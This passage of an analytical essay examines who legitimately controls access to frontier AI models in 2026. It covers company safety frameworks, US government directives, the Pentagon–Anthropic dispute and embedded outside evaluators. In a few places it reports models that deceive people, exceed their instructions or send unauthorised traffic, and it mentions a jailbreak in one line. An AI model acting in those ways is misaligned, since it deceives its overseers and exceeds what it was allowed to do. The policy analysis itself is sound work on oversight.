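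Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and no nonprofit or trust oversees it. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, the company must make a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, called a safety case, before it releases a model that has reached certain dangerous capabilities. A governance body inside the company reviews the safety case. The revision extended such reviews to some large internal deployments, but the reviewers still work for the company that wants to deploy the model.

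OpenAI's committee has the most direct formal power over a launch, because it can stop one. Anthropic's trustees are further from the business, but they would have to act through the directors they had elected, which is slow if a launch is a week away. Anthropic could give the Trust the power to delay launches, and OpenAI could add people to its committee who don't sit on the commercial board. Either change would be easier than creating a new institution.

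### Rules that a company can rewrite

In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that a ruler who can repeal the laws is not subject to them: "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". OpenAI's chief executive has a similar freedom under the Preparedness Framework, since the person who must comply with its rules can also change them unless the board steps in. The advisory group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and leadership then decides, as it does for a launch.

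Anthropic, for example, promised in an early version of its policy not to train more dangerous models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with one that dropped the promise. It argued that stopping alone would not help if less careful competitors carried on. That may be true, but competitors were always likely to carry on, and the promise was valuable mainly because it might one day require the company to act against its own interests.

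Rules can still constrain a company that has the power to amend them, if something holds it to the current version until it openly adopts a new one. Courts do this for parliaments, which can repeal their own laws but must openly pass a new law before the courts stop applying the old one. The attorneys general have written commitments from OpenAI about the committee's powers, which the company can't remove by editing a web page. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the current version of its Frontier Governance Framework. Employees can complain or resign, and journalists can compare the old text with the new, but neither will achieve much if the company doesn't mind the embarrassment.

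Developers can reasonably reply that fixed rules become outdated. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had already seen some of the answers, so it built a replacement from 20 more recent flaws. If its rules had permanently required the original test, OpenAI would have learned very little from the result. Failing to update a framework can also weaken it. OpenAI had no Critical standard ready for Astra because it had not updated its framework in time.

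OpenAI has since described stricter practices. In August it promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that another version was in preparation. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that any frontier training run of the kind that had caused concern over the summer should continue only with structured safety documentation. The company was still working on a framework to codify this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, sets out separate precautions for research, internal deployment and external deployment. These are improvements, but a company can abandon practices it has only described more easily than a rule it has promised to follow.

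Companies need to update their rules, but the person who wants a launch shouldn't be able to loosen them while that launch is pending. A company could tighten a rule immediately but apply a looser one only from the next model, after publishing the change and getting approval from directors with no role in the business. This would be a minor constraint at the current pace, since Anthropic's last two versions came about two months apart. The company would need an exception for emergencies, such as when a rule blocks an urgent security fix, and the same directors could grant it in writing.

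### Models that only the company uses

Most of these procedures lead up to a release, but a developer can use a model long before that. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the first outside partners did, and 15 weeks before the general public could use a model of that class. The Hugging Face break-in also happened during internal testing, so a perfect rule about releases would not have prevented it.

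The existing frameworks cover some internal use. OpenAI requires safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour before widely deploying a model with High cybersecurity capability among its staff. AI Lab Watch welcomed the attention to this danger but pointed out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers those safeguards. A model could therefore be very good at AI research, and so have access to much of the company's code, without triggering them. OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra. An OpenAI safety overview describes an alignment evaluation that could block the model from internal use.

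Whether a developer can legitimately exempt internal use from its release rules depends on why it restricts the model. If it withholds a model because strangers might use it to attack hospitals, it can consistently let its own staff use it under supervision, because it knows who they are and can see what they do. But if it withholds a model because the model deceives people and exceeds its instructions, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, the same danger exists inside the company. The danger may be worse there, because staff may give the model access to the systems that train its successors.

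OpenAI plans to keep using the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra to build later versions while it works on the failings that stopped the release. This is a reasonable way to repair a model, and it differs from giving engineers the shelved version for everyday work. Jackson complained that the public has to take OpenAI's word that it can do this without another breach.

Private use also raises a question of fairness, because each month of it can add to the developer's lead over the people it has excluded. Jeremy Howard raised this question about Fable 5's limits on AI research.

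Jacob Brinton has proposed that companies do research only with models they have released. This rule would remove the head start that companies get from using models privately. It would also let outsiders examine any model a company was using to develop its successor, and prevent a developer from quietly relying on a model it considered too dangerous for customers.

However, the rule could push developers towards releasing dangerous models. OpenAI gave up a product launch when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Under Brinton's rule, it would also have lost any chance to do research with the model, so its managers would have had a stronger motive to decide that two poor test results were good enough. The rule would also need an exception for safety work, since nobody can find out whether a model is deceptive without running it. Developers would then have a reason to label as much of their research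 as they could as safety work.

The rule's effect would also depend on what counts as a release. If giving Mythos Preview to about 50 partners counted, the rule would have kept the model out of Anthropic's research for six weeks. If only a general release counted, the delay would have been far longer, and a developer that was right to be cautious about public access would have fallen behind a less cautious one.

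A less drastic rule would require the same approval for widespread internal use as for a release. Before staff could use Heron for everyday work, the advisory group would get a report on what the model might do inside the company, and the board's committee could stop the plan. Small-scale testing would not need approval if it stayed within fixed limits on how many people used the model and which systems it could reach. The developer would still have a head start, but it could not treat its own use as a private matter when a failure could harm people outside. Someone would still have to check the company's records for "tests" that had turned into everyday work, which a committee without staff would struggle to do.

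## Whether government involvement makes access decisions legitimate

The checks inside AI companies depend mostly on people the companies chose. An elected government seems able to provide the democratic authority those people lack, because voters choose it and can replace it. Some critics of Project Glasswing wanted a body with that authority to set the criteria for access. They got a version of this in the summer of 2026, when the US government began to influence who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

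### From the June order to the July launch

On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Federal agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for sharing these models with the government. Developers could give the government a covered model up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licences for releasing models.

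The White House justified the order in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), by saying that more capable models raise security concerns that companies and government have to handle together, and that defenders such as rural hospitals and local utilities need better tools. It added that it does not pick winners and losers.

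Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the export-control directive barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone's access. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

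In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards, that essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and also found no risk beyond those that other public models present.

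Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that the government let Mythos 5 return in part after about two weeks. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added safeguards first. Lutnick's explanation, in Fortune (2026), was that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

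The government intervened before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to offer the model only to a few government-approved partners. A source said officials made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability and wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model on 26 June to roughly 20 customers, whom it did not name.

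Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the model's launch but had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI cooperated but wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested the model further, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the government's decision as a green light. A White House official disputed this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

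### The arrangement in December

In mid-July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. A source in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) said the White House would use it to approve which companies got new models, including through Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. An official repeated that these decisions belonged to the developers.

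The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August and went over it with developers on 4 August. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia among those present. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the text to the public. Gao (2026), in the Chinese business news report *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, said that the framework covered only closed models and that no single official was in charge.

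That order and framework are still the basis of the federal arrangement in December 2026, since Congress has not passed a law to replace them. It is hard to tell how much control the government exercises through them. OpenAI and Anthropic now take applications for their restricted models under their own names and requirements. OpenAI cited no outside approval when it decided in September that its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra were sufficient. The companies therefore seem to make most of the decisions again, though they may consult officials privately, and the Commerce Department could send another directive.

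### A decision that neither side claims

A president's power over a company comes from the constitution and from laws, not simply from winning an election. The 12 June directive had at least some connection to such a law, since Congress has authorised export controls for decades, but legislators probably did not have in mind a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

The GPT-5.6 preview had a much weaker legal basis. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the president took control of releases without explicit authority from Congress. The June order itself disclaims any such power.

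Suppose a security firm asked OpenAI for access to GPT-5.6 in June and was not on the list of 20. OpenAI could tell the firm that it had limited the preview because the government asked, while the White House could say the choice was OpenAI's. If the White House is right, OpenAI made the decision with no better mandate than it had before. If the press reports are right, officials made the decision and denied it, so voters could not hold them responsible. Either way, the fact that the government was elected does little to justify turning the firm away.

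A company in OpenAI's position would have found it hard to refuse the government's request, which came while a government order had made its rival Anthropic's two best models unavailable. Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst whom Gao quotes, called the system "soft compliance", since a company cannot really refuse once the White House sees a security risk. A defender could reply that officials may ask for things and that OpenAI was free to decline. Governments do make informal requests of this kind, and companies often have good reasons to agree. OpenAI may have been willing anyway, since a source told Axios that it had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic lost its models.

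Congressman Don Beyer criticised the June order for the opposite reason, objecting that it still left release decisions to the companies (JURIST, *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Both criticisms can be fair, because an order can give a cautious official too little legal power and still leave a heavy-handed one too much informal power.

### Testing the government's decisions

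If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is accurate, the directive does badly on benefit. Officials could have given the company a few days to block the technique, or had it send all coding requests to a weaker model. Instead, hospitals and banks that used Fable 5 lost it for nearly three weeks, and security teams using Mythos 5 also lost access at first. The government may have known of something worse, in which case an emergency could excuse acting without an explanation on 12 June, but not withholding one for the rest of the summer. In early August, five Democratic senators were still asking for the basis of the restriction.

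The GPT-5.6 preview is easier to justify. It delayed the general launch by 13 days and gave government testers time with a model that both they and OpenAI considered about as capable as Mythos 5. A delay that short is reasonable for a check on a model that might help people break into important systems. OpenAI said the model did not cross OpenAI's risk threshold, but an outside check is useful because a company can be wrong about its own product. Nobody has published what the tests found, so outsiders cannot tell whether the extra time improved anything.

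The government is less open about its criteria than Anthropic and OpenAI, which both publish at least some of theirs. The law firm A&O Shearman pointed out that the June order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described whitelist membership as perhaps one of the most sought-after things in corporate America.

The government has a good reason to keep its hacking tests secret, because developers could train a model to do badly on a test they had seen, and foreign spies would learn what the NSA worries about. That reason does not justify keeping the procedure secret. An official told The Next Web that the framework was not classified, but that this did not mean the White House had to "broadcast" it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to regulating such important technology through "secret,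 voluntary rules".

Secrecy also affects competition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that groups on the left and right wanted the framework's text published, and that most open-source developers had not seen it. A large company that knows the rules can plan a launch around them, while a start-up may learn of a problem only when an official calls.

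Doubts about a model's safeguards are a relevant reason to delay its release, but restricting access by nationality addresses that concern poorly. A jailbreak works equally well for American and foreign criminals, and most foreigners with an Anthropic account were no threat to anyone. Officials could reply that foreign intelligence services are among the most dangerous attackers and that export law was the quickest tool they had. That would explain why they used it, but it is still a poor match for the danger because it excludes a Danish hospital while allowing an American gang to use the model.

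It is hard to judge whether officials treated similar cases alike, because they have not published an explanation that would let anyone check. Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also do what the demonstration had shown, yet GPT-5.5 stayed on the market. Officials may have thought that any flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was more serious because Fable 5 was the stronger model, which would be a reasonable distinction.

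This matters more because the administration and Anthropic were already in a separate dispute. The Center for American Progress conceded that the action on the models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar, but it worried about what the same powers could allow. In its example, officials secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out because the list of partners is unpublished and there are no criteria.

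People and companies that the government excludes have almost no way to appeal. Like most executive orders, this one states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most ordinary court review of federal agencies, though a company can still challenge a decision as unconstitutional. Anthropic got its models back through 18 days of negotiation, but a small firm whose products depended on Fable 5 had nobody to negotiate with.

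Governments should have an advantage in outside enforcement, because courts and legislators can check them. The senators' letter shows that legislators can at least ask questions. But they cannot easily examine a framework that officials keep from the public, or a decision that officials say they never made.

### What published law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the EU's AI Act set public duties for developers but do not determine who their customers are.

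| | June order and framework | SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Main duties | None formally | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents |
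| First users | Chosen by developer and government together | Chosen by the developer | Chosen by the developer |
| Enforcement | None under the order, though export controls are available | California's attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | The European Commission, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The thresholds count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, so a developer can work out for itself whether the law applies. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) also contrasts the classified American threshold with the EU's public criteria. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, since a smaller model trained on the right material could be better at hacking than a larger one. The NSA's tests probably measure the risk better, but nobody outside the process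 can check them.

Developers can follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code calls for a safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. The developer must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before putting it on the market, using criteria it has largely set itself. SB 53 leaves even more to the company, because it requires a framework without specifying how safe a model has to be.

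The EU has stronger enforcement powers than California. RUSI points to Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, which let the AI Office demand documents and evaluate a model, with help from independent experts. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Its power to fine developers of general-purpose models began in August 2026, and a company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A $1 million penalty in California would have little financial effect on such a company, although the publicity might harm it.

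A published law can still be unclear in parts. RUSI notes that the code calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but does not define the term. It also notes that developers are wary of opening their models to an office that can punish them.

Neither law would much help the water utility that applied for Heron. The developer would have to publish how it manages catastrophic risks, and California could penalise it for ignoring its own framework. But the developer could still reject the utility because it had no sales staff of its own in the country, and the utility would have no right to a reason or an appeal. These laws improve the mandate for safety decisions and their outside enforcement, but they hardly change decisions about individual applicants.

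A legislature can authorize emergency action in advance, as the EU did with the power to recall a model. Officials can then act within hours and explain themselves later. Without such a law, a defender of informal approval could object that legislation is too slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine the developer of a general-purpose model until more than five years later. No government could have waited that long to deal with Mythos 5.

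Anthropic accepted in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the directive did not meet that standard. The standard is a good one, even though a company can easily support a power that does not exist yet and object when officials improvise one. It also applies to Anthropic, which picked its first Glasswing partners without publishing criteria or offering appeals.

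### When access becomes a security matter

In security studies, "securitisation" means treating an issue as a threat so urgent that it justifies exceptional measures and fewer decision-makers. RUSI's Louise Marie Hurel argues that this is happening to AI access. Hurel accepts that advanced models deserve some attention from security officials, but is concerned that a few people now decide who may use a model, when and on what terms, with less debate and disclosure than ordinary politics would require.

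The June order supports this argument. It gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security, and gives the NSA's director the final say over which models it covers. Officials at these agencies know a lot about hacking but are less well placed to weigh a chemist's lost work or a start-up's lost customers. They also have little reason to try, because an NSA official who lets a dangerous model through will have to answer for it, while few people will ever hear about the research that a delay prevented.

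Hurel also warns that separate deals make developers easier to control. Each company negotiates with Washington alone, and the government's favor can bring lucrative contracts. A developer that refuses an informal request risks losing that favor to a rival. With a common published standard, a company would have something to point to when officials asked for more, though the pressure would remain.

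The argument is a weaker defence of how Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners in April, when even fewer people made the decision and no legislator had a formal part in it. Government involvement later brought in people with public duties. It could have brought in many more people at little risk, for example by letting hospitals, researchers and consumer groups comment on how officials should choose partners.

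Hurel says that attention to the strongest models can also crowd out more basic work, such as better login systems and protection against phishing. The government's plans were somewhat broader, since the June order also set up the clearinghouse for patches and provided for more security hiring.

### People who can vote for neither

A nurse in Copenhagen cannot vote for Anthropic's directors or for the US president. Under the June directive, she lost access to Fable 5 because of her nationality. An American nurse lost access too, but only because Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones in 90 minutes. If it could have, the American nurse would have kept her access, and the elected government would have had much less reason to hurry.

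Foreigners inside the United States also lost access to the model, because US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national in California as an export to that person's country. This included Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom had presumably helped to build the model.

Buchanan and Keohane warned that democracies tend to neglect foreigners. A government may reasonably put its own citizens' safety first, and few people would expect the United States to give Mythos 5 to a hostile intelligence service. But putting citizens first does not justify imposing large losses on everyone else for a small gain at home. British users lost Fable 5 overnight, even though the UK is a friendly country and its AI Security Institute had helped test the model's safeguards before the launch.

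In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was still unclear whether any foreign government, including allies, could be a trusted partner.

Leicht's essay *Cut Off*, written before the directive, predicted that access abroad would shrink for reasons beyond security. Running a frontier model takes so much computing power that new customers compete with existing ones for it, so a developer may not be eager to serve another country. Washington could also use access as leverage in unrelated disputes, such as trade talks. Leicht even suggests that the NSA might want to learn which secret software flaws a new model can find, so that it can use them before they are repaired. This last point is speculation, but the conflict of interest is real, because the NSA's director decides which models count as covered and the agency may sometimes gain when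 flaws in foreign software go unrepaired.

As a remedy, Leicht proposes that allies offer cheap energy for American data centres in return for contracts that guarantee access. If a developer broke its promise, the host country could cut the power. This would help a rich country with spare electricity much more than a hospital in Nairobi. A contract also would not override an export directive, though the developers would have a strong financial reason to lobby against such a directive.

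Countries can also stop relying on American models. RUSI lists projects such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia, and notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a Chinese model family. Anyone could download GLM-5.3 the month after Fable 5 returned. Barring foreigners from an American model therefore protects Americans less than it seems to, and pushes some of those excluded towards suppliers that Washington has no control over.

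### May a company refuse its own government?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic raises the reverse question of whether a developer can legitimately restrict the government's use of its model. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. Around March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described as effectively a blacklisting.

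The government's side has a serious democratic argument. Voters choose the people who command the armed forces, and Congress and the courts decide what those forces may do. Nobody elected Anthropic's managers to add further limits. A commander who relies on Claude also needs to know it will work, and a supplier that can change a model or switch it off might do so during an operation.

Anthropic can answer that an elected government's authority to act does not entitle it to everyone's help. A printer may turn down a government poster, and a doctor may refuse to take part in an execution, without claiming any authority to govern. Lazar's account of power supports this answer, because the Pentagon can do much more than a hospital can to a developer that turns it away. The Pentagon also had another supplier. Center for American Progress recounts that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified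 work a day after the government acted against Anthropic.

Anthropic's refusal would be harder to defend if every leading developer imposed the same limits. Together, the companies would then be setting military policy, much as Apple and Google together set policy on contact tracing. Anthropic's conduct would also be harder to defend if it had accepted a contract for unrestricted use and then secretly weakened the model. Instead, it stated its conditions openly before a deal, which gave the Pentagon the chance to say no.

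The Pentagon was equally free to buy from someone else. The designation went further by treating the company as a danger to the government's supply chain, not merely an unsuitable supplier. By May the White House was working on guidance that would let agencies bypass the designation and use new Anthropic models. Officials may have thought Claude was risky in weapons systems but safe for repairing software. If so, a narrower restriction would have fit that concern better.

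The courts have disagreed. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's argument about Anthropic's ability to influence its own models. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

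The majority's reason is relevant to security, but it would apply to any developer that keeps control of its model, including OpenAI. The government could reply that only Anthropic had shown it might use that control to limit the military. But that reply would make Anthropic's stated views the main difference between it and its rivals, which is close to what the California court objected to.

A contract could deal with much of the practical danger. Anthropic could list the uses it rules out and promise not to alter or withdraw a model during an operation, and the Pentagon could buy from another supplier for those uses. If Congress decided that this left the country badly defended, it could pass a law requiring developers to supply the military. If Anthropic still refused, it would be rejecting a public decision by an elected legislature, and would need a much better reason than it needs to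 turn down a contract.

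## Proposals for holding developers to account from outside

An order from Congress to supply the military would settle developers' duties to only one customer. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act are broader and require developers to explain how they manage severe risks. But most close inspection of unreleased models still happens because a company has agreed to it.

Proposals to give outsiders a larger role range from requiring a written record of each decision to creating a regulator that could forbid a launch. They differ most in what outsiders could do if they disagreed with the developer. Under Bovens's definition, a developer is accountable only if it may face consequences as well as questions.

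### A name on every decision

After a large organisation makes a bad decision, it can be hard to find out who made it. To prevent this, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose in *Who Can Say No?* that developers write a record before each important decision. The developer would name the people who supplied the evidence, anyone who challenged the decision, and the person who made it. It would also note whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and later update the record with what happened.

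The records would also cover decisions made before a launch, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. For example, OpenAI's staff advised in June 2026 that a suspicious test did not have to be stopped, and the record would name whoever accepted that advice.

An outside supervisor would read the full record. The public would get a summary that gives the name of the person responsible, whether anyone objected, and the outcome. The supervisor would keep the objectors' names confidential so that a junior engineer could object without risking her career.

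If a decision led to serious harm, a public review would judge it by what people knew at the time. Judging people only by results can lead them to avoid risks they should take. A surgeon can keep a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients, and a developer could avoid blame by refusing every applicant it had doubts about.

One objection is that a company can keep excellent records and ignore them. OpenAI already documents its advisory group's reasoning, but its chief executive can still launch against the group's advice. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept the point, writing that "the name is decoration" if the record can change nothing.

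They would therefore give the supervisor the power to stop some of the company's actions. The supervisor would be a team inside the company with the same access as an employee. All participating developers would pay into a fund for these teams, and an independent body would run it, so that no company paid its own supervisor directly. The team would take a concern to a named senior manager, then to the board and finally to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. One person who did not report to the chief executive could halt a few actions on a published list: starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting AI agents work outside a closed test environment.

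This could begin as a contract between the developers and the independent body, which doesn't exist yet. Banking has a precedent. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks ran a clearing house that examined members when rumours spread, published its findings and suspended or expelled members that failed. But a developer facing an expensive halt to its work could leave the contract or move the work abroad, and Rosenbacke and colleagues think lasting oversight will need a law. A supervisor must also be willing to use its powers. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

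For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask developers only to publish the decision records, a map of who holds which power, and figures on how long they take to build and check each model. This is the easiest part to adopt but has the least force. They hope customers and investors will apply some pressure. A hospital could refuse to buy from a developer that cannot say who approved a model, but it may not feel able to refuse if it badly needs a flaw-finding model. Three of the four researchers work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in seeing it adopted.

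### When models arrive faster than reviews

The first published time would be how long the developer took to build a model, from the start of training until the model was ready for release. The second would be how long an independent team took to complete a review that it had defined in advance.

Suppose a developer finishes a new model every two months, and one outside team needs three months to review each. When the team finishes reviewing the first model, the second is a month old. The team finishes reviewing the sixth model eight months after that model was ready, as the developer completes its tenth. A second team would stop the backlog from growing, but each review would still end after the next model was ready.

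Rosenbacke and colleagues don't treat any ratio between the two times as safe, since a short review can be excellent and a long one can be poor. They are more concerned about "review debt", the unanswered questions that a developer carries from one model into the next. Under their proposal, each developer would publish, in advance, a rule about what it must finish before its next major step. Everyone could then see when a developer broke its rule, even if nobody could enforce it.

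Developers could manipulate the figures by starting the clock late or by defining a completed review narrowly, so the supervisor, once established, would keep both clocks. Recording how long a company takes to understand a warning would also be useful. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

Records and review times would mainly improve publicity. They would also help with relevant reasons, because a manager who overruled a warning would have to respond to it, and with consistency, if the supervisor compared records. They would provide outside enforcement only once the supervisor could block a decision.

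### Evaluators with desks and badges

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), committed the company on 12 September to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how the company trained its models. Ough (2026) added in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that the evaluators would have desks, badges and the right to publish key findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI, also on 12 September.

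Six days later, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make such arrangements credible. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, as well as Seth Lazar and Nathan Lambert. The signatories set five conditions:

- *Independence.* Developers do not own or govern the evaluators, have no other significant business with them, and do not make payment depend on the findings.
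- *Variety.* Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements.
- *Openness.* Evaluators can publish their findings and speak freely to the board. The developer can redact only for a few reasons, such as security or privacy, and within a time limit.
- *Protection.* The developer does not retaliate, and the evaluators can expect their funding to survive an unflattering report.
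- *Access.* Evaluators see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, and can talk to staff in private.

Anthropic has come closer to these conditions than OpenAI has. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work, and that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture would also act as evaluators. Syzov's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives details of METR's terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, described its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

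| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR like colleagues | Freely only with staff OpenAI has approved beforehand |
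| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in set categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four organisations evaluating OpenAI can read its internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to its employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people it has not yet approved.

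The other projects at OpenAI are also limited. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work on whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's project looked a lot like contract work. He welcomed the programme but concluded that it did not meet Altman's promise. That seems right, since having to get permission to talk to staff is a restriction few employees face.

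The first important test of the arrangement at Anthropic came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to give its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

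This is a good reason, because publishing the evidence might have caused some of the harm that METR was assessing. But a company could give the same reason to hide embarrassing evidence. Because METR can tell the difference and readers cannot, its right to say publicly whether a redaction was justified is valuable. According to NPR, the report raised concern about AI building its own successors despite the gaps, and some people in the field called for new regulation.

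### Can an evaluator be independent of the company it evaluates?

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and holds no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thought an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

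*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the organisations behind the letter. Many of them grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI, and the same people turn up in several places. Page Hedley, who signed the letter and runs the standards group Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

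These ties could bias an evaluator in opposite directions. Friends at Anthropic might make it more lenient, while donors who fear a catastrophe might prefer it to find danger. Neither group gives it much reason to ask how a restriction hinders a biochemist or a water utility. Admitting evaluators with different funders would help. Requiring evaluators to have no ties would be hard, because few people can understand a training run without having worked with someone who trains models professionally.

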